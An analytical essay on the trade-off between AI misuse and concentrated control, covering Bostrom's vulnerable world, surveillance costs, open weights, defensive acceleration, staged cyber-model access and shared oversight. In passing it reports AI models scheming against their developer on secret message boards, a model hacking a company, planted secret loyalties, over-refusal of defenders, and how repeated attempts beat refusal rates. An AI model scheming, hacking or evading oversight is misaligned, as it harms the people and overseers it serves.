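The dilemma arises only if protecting people from malicious individuals means giving somebody overwhelming power, and preventing overwhelming power means letting everyone have the technology. Otherwise, governments could work on preventing both mass harm and domination, as a city can prepare for both floods and fires.

### Four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world

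Bostrom lists four ways in which a vulnerable world, where continued progress would otherwise very probably lead to devastation, could become safe:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change people's motives, so that there is no longer a large population with the usual human variety of them.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Establish effective global governance.

He thinks the first two have limited promise. Stopping technology altogether would mean ending invention everywhere, and permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. It is more practical to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which he calls "differential technological development". This can buy time, but it isn't enough if destruction remains easier than protection however far science advances. Changing motives would help little, since a single willing person may be enough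 to cause catastrophe.

That leaves policing and governance, which deal with different dangers. If anyone could destroy a city and a few people could not be deterred, states would have to catch those people while they were still preparing.

Governance is meant to address what Bostrom calls a Type-2a vulnerability, in which powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do it. His example is a "safe first strike". Suppose nuclear submarines had been easy to track during the Cold War and missile launches very hard to detect. Whichever side attacked first would have destroyed the other and suffered fairly little damage itself. Quite ordinary leaders might then attack out of fear that the other side was about to, whereas only a very unusual person would want to release a deadly pathogen.

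Watching citizens more closely does not remove that fear, and Bostrom thinks it could make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. The remedy is an authority that can inspect every state and make it give up the weapon. He includes AI among the technologies that might create a Type-2a vulnerability. In a race to superintelligence, for instance, the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

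Some weapons would require both remedies. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single country that failed to police its citizens would endanger everyone. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if it refuses to police its citizens because its constitution protects privacy. Someone would therefore need the power to compel governments too. Under his hypothesis, he notes, this could be one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on the rest of the world in an emergency. Here the first danger does lead to the second, since sole command of the best AI is one way a state might become that dominant.

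### What perfect policing would cost

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. He gives the device a deliberately Orwellian name, the "freedom tag." AI analyzes the video and sound in real time. If it detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer through the tag or send the police or a drone. People may take off the tag only in places where other sensors can watch them. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuses.

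Bostrom says that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is an assumption rather than an estimate, but cameras, data storage and AI analysis have been getting cheaper, and he thinks the savings from preventing ordinary crime could outweigh the expense.

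The system's mistakes would probably be a bigger problem than the price of its equipment. If one person in a million is willing to cause mass destruction and can't be deterred, there are 8,000 such people in the world. Suppose the system catches all of them but also wrongly accuses one innocent person in 10,000. It would lock up about 800,000 innocent people, or a hundred for every real plotter. Bostrom expects the public would accept this ratio if a few great cities had already been destroyed.

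It would also have to catch almost every terrorist. If all 8,000 tried and the police stopped 99.9% of them, eight would get through. To keep the chance of even one success below 1%, the police would have to stop about 99.9999%. The weapon needs to work only once, so a system that catches most terrorists, as a good police force might, would be of little use against it.

Bostrom concedes that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority force its views on everyone. A world government would also be a single point of failure. If people with a harmful ideology took control of it, they might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He claims only that the possibility of a vulnerable world is a reason in favor of his remedies, not that they would be desirable overall.

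Building the system would take years, while instructions for a terrible weapon might spread within days, so waiting until the weapon appears could be too late. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it is risky even if nobody intends to activate it. Designers could reduce the risk by requiring several independent parties to agree before the system operates. He also suggests that a careful system built in calm times could prevent a worse one built in a panic. That is possible, but a frightened government might instead take over the careful system and remove its safeguards.

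Nielsen asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks and preserve at least as much liberty as people have now. He finds it encouraging that most existing systems are poorly designed for this, since they have little outside oversight and rarely divide the work among people with different motives. He also notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens, yet seems to have done relatively little harm. But Apple has competitors, has to obey courts, and can't put anyone in prison, so its record supports keeping surveillance away from people with police powers more than it supports giving them a better system.

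### The argument for central control

Bostrom stops short of recommending his remedies. Some people who worry about the spread of AI go further and argue that control by a few is unavoidable:

1. Sufficiently advanced AI will let whoever has it make cheap weapons of enormous destructive power.
2. At least one of these weapons will have no workable defense.
3. Once many people have such a weapon, threats of retaliation will not restrain them all.
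4. So somebody has to stop everyone else from getting this kind of AI in the first place.
5. To do this, the controller has to be stronger than everyone else.

Training gets cheaper every year, so the longer a controller waits, the more people it will have to watch and the further it will have to intrude into their lives. Supporters of the argument think the most likely controllers are the American and Chinese governments, perhaps acting together after taking over their leading AI companies. Other people could still use AI, for example to discover medicines, but only versions that the controller had restricted.

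The argument depends mostly on premise 2, and the words "at least one" make that premise easier to believe than it first appears. Suppose there are 20 candidate weapons, and each independently has a 10% chance of being both cheap and impossible to defend against. The chance that at least one is both is 88%, and perfect defenses against the others would not help. Supporters' candidates include superintelligence that nobody controls and "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in living things, which immune systems might fail to recognize.

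But the argument needs more than a weapon without a defense. Nobody has a reliable defense against nuclear weapons, yet only nine countries have them, partly because the materials are difficult to make and governments can watch for attempts to make them. For control of AI to be the only option, a weapon has to require no scarce material, no unusual equipment and no long preparation that others might notice. Otherwise the authorities could step in. If the chance that a candidate meets all these conditions is 1% rather than 10%, the chance that at least one of the 20 does falls to 18%. The 1% and 10% are invented, but the result depends heavily on what counts as having no defense.

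The last step is also hasty. The United States and the Soviet Union both worked to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, though neither was superior to the other. Several governments could similarly restrict dangerous AI while limiting each other's power. The countries they shut out would still have good reason to fear them, but no single government would rule everyone.

If one government sought superiority over all the others, it could create the Type-2a danger that Bostrom describes, because a state that expected a rival to disarm it permanently would have a strong reason to attack first. The government seeking superiority would also have to move quickly, since open-weight models have recently been only months behind the best models.

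### Are states the greater danger?

Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, argues that Bostrom's global surveillance state would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. He says governments caused many of the deadliest events in history by killing or starving their own people. To prevent disasters forever, a world state would first have to stay in power, so it would crush dissent, look for scapegoats, and hold back any invention that might strengthen a rival group. It would also want the most dangerous technologies for itself, such as nuclear weapons and AI that watches everyone and can summon armed police.

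He adds that a government that can solve a problem may not solve it. Most states could stop subsidizing fossil fuels tomorrow but choose not to. The interest groups that obtain these subsidies would also try to capture a world state, where they would have far more to gain.

This is a serious objection, but the history behind it comes from a time when private individuals could not kill millions of people. It therefore shows what rulers have done with enormous power, but not what private individuals would do with it. Tabarrok acknowledges that none of his historical examples quite reached the 15% of world population that Bostrom's definition of devastation requires. He objects to a world government that watches everyone, but allows that a more moderate increase in the policing of particularly dangerous technologies could do some good.

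Tabarrok recommends faster and broader technological progress instead of a surveillance state, because new inventions can be antidotes to dangerous ones. Suppose ten balls remain in Bostrom's urn, one black and one its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes out before the antidote half the time. If they draw five at a time, this happens only 28% of the time, because the two often come out together.

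The calculation assumes that every danger has an antidote and that people can use it as soon as they discover it. But a new vaccine takes months to manufacture and distribute. More fundamentally, the calculation will not reassure anyone who accepts premise 2, that at least one weapon has no workable defense.

Nielsen raises a subtler problem for that premise. He thinks vulnerable and friendly worlds lie on a continuum, and that how dangerous a technology is depends on the other technologies and institutions around it. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous when there are fire-resistant materials, firefighters and building codes. Likewise, a weapon could have no defense when it first appears but become manageable twenty years later. He doubts that avoiding the danger is worth living under Big Brother, and suspects there are alternatives, though he has not settled on one.

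### Controls that need no monopoly on AI

One way to partly avoid the dilemma is to control something other than AI. Bostrom suggests that governments could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes it. Suppliers could check who their customers are, and laboratories could check the backgrounds of people who work with dangerous organisms. Governments could also spend more on detecting outbreaks and filtering air.

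These measures also concentrate control, but over something of little use for ruling people. A company that can refuse a suspicious order for DNA can't use that power to defeat an army or silence the press. AI is useful for almost everything, so whoever controls access to it gains power over far more than pandemics. Guarding against a biological attack therefore brings on the danger of domination only if the attack can't be stopped by controlling something narrower than AI.

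Narrow controls have gaps. Bostrom points out that countries do not coordinate their rules for laboratories, so an attacker can look for a country with lax rules. He also says the rules focus on samples of dangerous organisms, while information and equipment are becoming more important. If 95% of DNA suppliers screened their orders, they would stop fewer than 95% of attackers, because a patient attacker would look for a supplier that does not screen.

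Tabarrok similarly criticizes bans in general. A ban on using lasers to enrich uranium would stop companies such as GE and Hitachi from doing so for nuclear power, but would have much less effect on North Korea. Governments would need an international agreement with real enforcement to close such gaps. An agreement on DNA orders would at least require much less of them than one on all advanced AI.

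Bostrom warns that targeted measures protect against only some dangers, perhaps temporarily, and that protecting against dangers in general may require fundamental changes in policing and governance. He is right, but that doesn't justify accepting the drawbacks of general protection before anyone knows that the targeted measures have failed.

### One Western project or several?

Some plans for governing AI would merge the leading Western developers into a single project, probably with close ties to the US government. This would mean choosing between the two dangers, because a merger could make AI harder to steal while concentrating control of it. Hadshar and Davidson (2024), who wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* with a third researcher, examine the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a research note for the organization Forethought.

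A merged project would have fewer security systems for thieves to break into, more money to spend on each, and probably access to the government's best protection. If three separate projects each had an independent 20% chance of having their model stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 49%, compared with 20% for a single, equally secure project.

The real benefit could be much smaller. If one foreign intelligence service is attacking all three projects and can break into either all of them or none, the risk is 20% with or without a merger. Hadshar and Davidson also think a single project would be a more tempting target, so rivals might attack it earlier and harder. A very large project might have more people and buildings to protect than the separate ones did. The government could also provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them, without merging them.

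They conclude that a merger's effect on theft is unclear, but that it is more likely to keep AI from weaker thieves than from China, which would have both the means and an even stronger motive to steal it. If so, a merger would do more to limit wide access than to protect an American lead.

Merging Western companies into a single project would also have mixed effects on safety. With no Western rivals, the project would have less reason to neglect safety to stay ahead. But companies also compete to look responsible, and they examine each other's systems for faults. A merger would end both. Regulation might prevent the worst shortcuts while keeping these benefits.

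Merging Western AI developers could either ease or increase the pressure of competition with China. Combining all Western computing power might widen the American lead, which would leave more time for caution. But bureaucracy might slow the project down, and China might respond by merging its own developers or by trying to hold the United States back, for example with a blockade of Taiwan. If the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, it might also find it politically harder to pause at the critical time.

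The effect on concentration is the clearest of the three. A merger would remove the outside experts who are best able to expose misconduct or discover that someone had given the AI a secret loyalty. The merged project would have little commercial reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the government than several companies could, since they would all have to deal with the same president. The government could let other companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, or limit what the project may do with its money. But a later government could reverse these policies, whereas a company that faces competitors has to sell good products to survive.

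Forethought's best guess is that merging is "probably net bad", mainly because it concentrates power, though Forethought is very uncertain and puts more weight on improving whichever arrangement comes about. Its view seems reasonable because much of the protection against theft is available without a merger, while the merger itself causes much of the concentration.

A project run by several governments might concentrate power less than one run by the United States alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores that possibility, and a related Forethought note tentatively concludes that such a project is feasible and desirable. Whether it would help depends on whether each government could actually stop the others from misusing it.

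### When the dilemma holds

The dilemma allows wide access and concentrated control to occur together, but it is also possible to have neither. Suppose thirty competing companies in ten countries had equally good AI, and each cut off customers who asked for help with a weapon. Malicious people would not have unstoppable access, and no small group would have the best AI to itself. This situation is logically consistent, though it might be hard to maintain.

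It is also possible to prevent domination without giving everyone unrestricted access. Courts, legislatures and rival companies could have AI as good as the government's without anyone publishing the models' parameters. Thieves would then have more organizations to steal a model from, so there is some trade-off, but it is much smaller than the one between a monopoly and free downloads for everyone.

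Both dangers also come in degrees, and whether there is a true dilemma depends on what partial control achieves. Suppose that with no control there is a 40% chance of mass harm and no chance of domination, and that with total control there is a 40% chance of domination and no chance of mass harm. The table shows three possible results of a level of control halfway between these, assuming the two dangers are independent.

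| Effect of halfway control | Mass harm | Domination | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stops most attacks and gives the controllers little power | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| It halves the first danger and brings half of the second | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| It stops no attacks, because one leak is enough | 40% | 20% | 52% |

In the first two cases, halfway control is better than either extreme, and in the first it is much better. The dilemma holds fully only in the third case, where a compromise makes things worse, so a government has to choose between no control and total control.

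The dilemma arises only if a weapon is both cheap and impossible to defend against. If either condition is missing, partial measures help. Nuclear weapons are hard to defend against but expensive, so governments can restrict the materials, and each restriction reduces the number of people who can make them. When an attack is cheap but exploits a software flaw that the developer can repair, defenders can limit the damage even if many people can attack.

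Even a weapon that is cheap and impossible to defend against might not stay that way. Bostrom says a vulnerability closes when protection becomes affordable, and the world would then no longer need anyone to control access to AI. But a controller stronger than everyone else could refuse to give up its power.

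## Can access be shared in a way that avoids both dangers?

Partial control might work better than either extreme, but it still has to be designed. By 2026, four proposals had serious support. The first is to give everyone the most capable AI and rely on users to keep each other in check. The second is to accept that capabilities will spread and build defenses before they do. The third, which Anthropic and OpenAI have tried, is to give a dangerous capability to selected defenders before anyone else. The fourth and least developed is to let everyone use advanced AI through monitored services, under rules that the companies running them do not write alone.

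### Giving it to everyone

In July 2026, American AI executives were arguing with the US government over a possible ban on Chinese models (Fortune, 2026). On July 24, a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). It began with 25 signatories and had more than 270 by August 3, according to Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*. OpenAI and Google signed it, but Anthropic is not on the August list.

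The letter's signatories concede that developers lose control of an open-weight model once it is released, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban, because attackers will use advanced AI and defenders need models about as good. They also argue that outsiders can examine an open model and find its faults, whereas having only a few closed models would leave everyone dependent on systems that can fail in ways only their owners see. These arguments are mostly about computer security. The letter does not mention biological weapons, which are much harder to defend against.

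Krikorian (2026), chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the letter, argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that a company can cut off only its own customers. He says the people everyone worries about were never customers and can download a Chinese model instead. This is true once an open model is good enough for the attack they have in mind. Until then, closing an account does deny someone the capability, and publishing an equally good model would remove that protection.

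The fullest case for broad distribution is Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published on August 10, 2026. A Meta model had hacked another company days earlier, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, he says, one person with superintelligent hacking AI could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, they would use it to secure every system. He also expects defenders to stay ahead of criminals because they will have more computing power to run the same models and will sometimes have better ones.

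A court is an unusually favorable example because a judge makes both sides follow the same rules and hears each of them before deciding. A hacker, by contrast, chooses the target and the moment, and the victim may not know that an attack has started.

Defenders' greater computing power also helps them less than it seems to. Suppose they have 1,000 times as much as a group of attackers, but split it evenly among 10,000 organizations. Attackers who concentrate on one organization then have ten times its computing power. Zuckerberg's argument is stronger for software that all 10,000 use, because one repair can protect them all.

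David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute criticizes Zuckerberg's plan more broadly in Open Forum's *Balance of terror*. He compares it to giving 8.3 billion people very big guns and hoping that the good ones outshoot the bad. During the Cold War, strategists spent careers looking for a stable balance between two nuclear powers, and Wroe doubts that one would easily emerge among billions of people. Even if it did, a period of devastating cyberattacks might come first. The comparison is a little unfair because AI, unlike a gun, can also repair a hospital's software, and Wroe grants that AI is more than a weapon. But he is right that equal access does not mean equal power. Where attacking is easier than defending, giving both sides the same tool helps the attacker more.

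Zuckerberg treats biology separately. He wants AI companies to keep reducing biological risks in their models and governments to control dangerous materials. He also notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused serious trouble. He says society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples emerge. For an open-weight model, that could be too late, because the first example might be a pandemic, and by then the model would be on thousands of computers. Wroe finds the exception for biology telling, because a strategy that can't cover the most dangerous use may not be reliable for the others.

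Broad distribution would probably help prevent concentrated control, but less than Zuckerberg hopes. Meta plans to auction extra computing power, so people with more money could run more AI. Truthout notes that Nvidia dominates advanced AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing. All four companies signed the letter on open weights, and they would still own much of what people need to run open models at scale.

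Zuckerberg also describes a way his balance could fail. If AI learned to improve itself, it might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. A developer using 1% of the world's computing power for such AI would then have slightly more effective capacity than everyone else combined. He proposes that Meta and like-minded companies own enough computing power to keep up in self-improvement while reserving most of it for ordinary people. The balance would then depend on how a few large companies behaved, no matter how many people had accounts with them.

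He hopes AI agents serving different people would keep each other in check, as people do. But people can check each other partly because each person can do only so much alone. AI can copy itself, and a thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake or work together. Platformer criticizes Zuckerberg for turning AI safety into a question of who holds power, when it is unclear whether people can control these systems at all. It points to reports that OpenAI's models schemed against the company for months on secret message boards.

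The technologist Ramez Naam defends a similar vision but says more about its drawbacks. In *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) compares AI to the printing press and quotes a papal bull of 1501 in which Alexander VI called for full control of the presses because they could spread serious evils. He expects hacking to get worse in the near term, because attackers adapt quickly, but thinks software will favor defenders in the long run. He adds that many current attacks come from people who trick closed commercial models into helping them. In a shorter essay, Naam says the burden of proof is on people who want tight control. He thinks more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments.

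Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose "a material extinction risk." A terrorist attack that used AI to kill ten million people would not meet this demanding standard, because humanity would survive and the AI would not have acted by itself. So Naam and his critics may disagree more about how much harm would justify restrictions than about what will happen.

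Naam's case for plural AI also doesn't depend entirely on open models. He says several competing companies with closed models are already far less risky than one, and that open weights reduce the risk further. Competition among closed models could therefore provide much of the protection he wants without letting anyone download the most dangerous models. He would also like developers to use their AI to check each other's, which should work better than having copies of one model check themselves.

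Sam Altman of OpenAI has used similar language. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* reports that he criticized people so worried about AI's risks that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety." But OpenAI restricted its best hacking model a few weeks after signing the letter.

### Building defenses first

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also fears concentrated power, but he thinks many supporters of decentralized AI pay too little attention to defense. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, recommends technologies that make defense easier than attack without giving more power to a central authority. (The name is short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration.)

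He wants all of this at once because he thinks leaving out any one part would cause problems. If people spread technology without improving defense, they constantly risk a catastrophe, or a protector who makes himself permanent ruler. If they improve defense under central control, they have no protection from whoever holds that control. If they try to hold back technology in general, they lose its benefits, and whoever cheats gets ahead.

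In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) applies this to engineered diseases. AI 2027 is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one version, AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Buterin suggests that cleaner indoor air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, tests that detect infection immediately by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18. In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects about 15 others. With all three protections, that would fall to about 0.8, and the outbreak would die out.

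This works only if nearly everyone has the protections. Suppose each of the three covers a random half of the occasions on which the disease could spread, independently of the other two. They would then reduce spread by factors of only 1.6, 1.5 and 1.2, or about 2.9 combined, and each person with measles would still infect about five others. A country that refitted 5% of its buildings a year would take ten years to cover even half of them.

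Buterin replies that AI 2027 gives the attacker miraculous technology and should give defenders some too. He argues that if the best AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-best AI can install filters and sensors in buildings. Someone would still have to decide to install them, and in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a forum discussion of his post, one critic asks why people would not have built such defenses beforehand and notes that even COVID-19 did not lead to massive investment in them.

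Buterin also argues that imperfect defenses are useful because an attacker with a lot to lose will not risk a partial failure. Such defenses might deter a government or a powerful AI, but not Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, whose members would accept the risk. Even then, the defenses could save many of the victims.

Buterin concedes that advanced AI may arrive before the defenses do. If milder rules were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could be built to stop working unless three international bodies all signed a weekly authorization. Each authorization would apply to every chip, so nobody could switch off a rival's chips and keep their own running. This form of central control would be hard to use for domination, though any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI. He also expects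 armed forces to push for exemptions, which could leave them with the only advanced AI.

AI policy researcher Helen Toner's plan for using whatever time there is, set out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, starts from the falling cost of any given capability. A government that wants to track progress toward AGI can watch the few companies with enormous data centers. But to keep terrorists from getting help with smallpox, it has to restrict a fixed level of capability that keeps getting cheaper. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land because soil naturally contains a little. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* similarly credits the need for enriched uranium with whatever success nuclear controls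 have had, and stresses how much even those controls cost.

Toner therefore treats the delay before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could use it to help power and water companies improve their security, screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, and prepare to make vaccines quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines the general aim as reducing the harm expected once a given capability has spread to a given extent.

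Toner starts the buffer when experts can clearly forecast the capability, which may be before any model has it. Better testing can therefore start the buffer earlier, and delaying open releases can extend it. If forecasters recognize a new hacking capability six months before the first model has it, and open models catch up six months after that model, defenders get a year to prepare instead of the six months they would have had if they had waited for the first model.

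A year is enough to repair many programs, but not to refit a country's buildings. For some threats, extra time may not help. Buterin says his biological defenses do not cover mirror life, for example, though he expects it to work too slowly for a sudden victory. Toner also warns that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which might leave almost no buffer. She does not claim that her strategy will certainly work, or that it would handle loss of control. She prefers it because permanent restrictions would become more invasive and less effective each year.

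### Choosing who goes first

In April 2026, Anthropic chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave the model to about 50 organizations in a program called Project Glasswing. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, these included Amazon Web Services, Apple, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits and promised $4 million to open-source security groups, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI* reports.

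Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in their first month, the partners together found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which handles much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Anthropic model two versions earlier.

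Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Far fewer of the flaws it found there had reached the end of the process by late May.

| Stage | Serious flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate of what it had found | 6,202 |
| Checked so far, mostly by independent security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
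| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

If the unchecked findings are as reliable as the checked ones, the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, and maintainers had repaired about 2% of them. Anthropic expected many more repairs soon, because developers usually have 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. Businesses did much better with their own code, repairing more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. The main obstacle for open-source projects was therefore a shortage of people to check and repair flaws, which more access to AI that finds flaws would not solve by itself.

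This limits what a head start can achieve. Attackers could get a similar model within months, and any flaws that defenders have found but not repaired by then will still be there.

OpenAI took a similar approach in September with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach what it calls the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company planned to make Astra widely available but limit its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's existing program for trusted security users, but that OpenAI would not name the organizations. OpenAI planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, part of its program for defenders, and committed $1 billion in subsidized access to Daybreak over six months.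 Local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers could express interest.

Staged access works only if the version for ordinary customers refuses dangerous requests. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in OpenAI's tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI can make this harder by closing the attacker's account after the first few attempts.

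Refusals also affect people trying to protect their own systems. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) says that the leading models had been refusing many defenders' requests at high rates. OpenAI responded by giving vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses less. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* says the model can find unknown flaws and develop attacks that combine several of them. Defenders therefore need much the same abilities as attackers, so the company has to judge the person asking as well as the request.

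This gives the company a great deal of power, because it decides which banks and hospitals can find their flaws first, and an organization it turns down may have nobody to appeal to. It also has a financial interest in the outcome. According to Fortune, OpenAI regards selling defensive security as a critical source of revenue. All eight Glasswing partners named above are American, though Anthropic said it would work with allied governments to expand the program. Zuckerberg says in the Meta essay that the most dangerous scenario is for companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however responsible their reasons sound.

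The complaint is weaker when the restrictions are brief and several companies have separate programs. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations to the preview. In May, the company said it hoped to make similarly capable models generally available once it had strong enough safeguards. But Anthropic would decide when the safeguards were strong enough, and if it never decided that they were, staged access would become concentrated control.

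Zuckerberg instead proposes that developers give the government early copies of models still in training. Government engineers could then repair critical systems without delaying the public release. This would take some power away from the companies, but it would also give officials the best hacking AI before anyone else had it. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about this kind of exclusive access.

### Sharing control of the rules

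Under shared oversight, the model would stay on servers where the operator could notice misuse and cut people off, as in an ordinary commercial service. But a public or independent body would set the rules and hear appeals from people the operator had refused. Almost everyone could use advanced AI, and the operator would no longer decide alone who may do what with it.

In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* proposed something similar, saying the world would probably need an international authority like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. The authority would inspect any AI project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits, and restrict how the developer could deploy its models. But it would let individual countries decide questions such as what AI may say.

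Zuckerberg proposes a smaller step. Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria for releasing models and to check each release against them. He says it is in nobody's interest for him to decide alone. But the directors of a founder-controlled company can't be as independent as a regulator or a court. He would also like an industry-wide version. That would be better, but an industry body could still put the companies' common interests ahead of the public's.

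Truthout raises this concern about a different proposal, the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, in which employees of AI companies called for slower development. It says the letter's approach could make a few companies indispensable for both defining the dangers and writing the rules against them. A public body would also depend on those companies if only they had people who understood the technology. To avoid this, it would need its own experts and computing power, and the legal authority to overrule the companies.

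Wroe wants elected governments to regulate AI, and says nobody is proposing that governments have unlimited access while everyone else has none. That is mostly true of the people he is defending, but some writers argue that one or two governments must control the most dangerous AI. Public control protects people from domination only if courts, legislatures and voters can restrain those in control.

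Monitoring creates its own danger. People tell AI about their work, health and politics, so a government that could read these conversations would know a lot about its opponents. Zuckerberg wants people to have a fully private mode in which even Meta can't see what they ask, but he also wants AI companies to help the police identify people who misuse their systems. A company can't do both for the same conversation. One compromise would be to have software look only for a few subjects, such as making pathogens more infectious, and to require a court order before any person could read what it found. Some attackers would still get through by splitting their questions into harmless-looking parts.

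Shared oversight also depends on people needing the service. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that once terrorists can run capable models on their own hardware, nobody can detect the misuse or enforce safeguards. A rule that applies only to very large projects would also miss some developers, because as training gets cheaper, projects too small for the rule to cover could reach the same capabilities.

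Oversight of data centers could last longer than oversight of models, because using a model on a huge scale takes a vast number of chips. A public body could therefore still supervise AI-run research, surveillance or cyberattacks on that scale after the models had spread. These are among the uses that would matter most to someone trying to dominate everyone else.

### Comparing the four

| | Effect on misuse | Effect on concentration | How long it stays workable |
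|---|---|---|---|
| Broad distribution | Helps defend widely used software, but also helps attackers, especially in biology | Weakens the sellers of closed models more than the owners of data centers | Access lasts, but nobody can reverse it if defenses fail |
| Defense first | Reduces harm even from attackers with unrestricted models, except where no defense exists | Adds little central power if the defenses are local | Many years once built, though building may take too long |
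| Staged access | Gives defenders time to make repairs | Makes the developer a gatekeeper | Until open models catch up, recently within months |
| Shared oversight | Stops some misuse of the services it covers | Divides power if the overseers are independent, but may enable surveillance | Until people can run equally good models themselves, and longer for uses that need data centers |

These proposals work better together. Staged access gives defenders a few months, which help little unless they have the staff and money to use them. Independent overseers could decide who counts as a defender and set a date by which the developer must either widen access or justify the delay. Everyone else could then use the capability through a monitored service, and developers could publish open-weight models with that capability once the defenses were in place.

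If no defense is possible, staged access and monitored services only delay the danger. Governments would have to rely on controlling physical materials, or developers would have to avoid creating the capability. Even where defense is possible, the plan requires every developer near the frontier to wait, because releasing one open-weight model early would end the waiting period for everyone.

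## Does the dilemma defeat the argument for racing?

Any plan to hold back dangerous capabilities until defenses are ready requires every leading developer to wait, and advocates of racing think a country that waits will lose to one that does not. Their opponents can use the dilemma to object that winning gains a country little if access to advanced AI spreads quickly, and is dangerous if control stays with a few. Advocates have replies to both objections, and some of the replies are good.

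### If access spreads quickly

When access spreads quickly, everyone else soon gets what the winner of a race paid to develop. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by months, and a rival government with good spies might catch up sooner.

A leading country that raced without securing its labs might even help its rival win. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner warns that a country that stole a model able to do AI research could start an intelligence explosion of its own. If the thief were less cautious than the leader, it could reach superintelligence first.

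Racing also gives malicious people the technology sooner. Suppose that without a race, the first model able to design a dangerous pathogen would appear in 2032 and an open-weight model would match it six months later. If racing brings the first model forward by two years, the open one will probably also arrive about two years sooner. Governments improving ventilation or building vaccine factories would lose two years of preparation. Aschenbrenner has a similar worry about rogue states. The US government believes that North Korea has a national program to develop biological weapons but only a limited ability to engineer organisms. He asks what would happen if millions of superintelligent AIs removed that limit.

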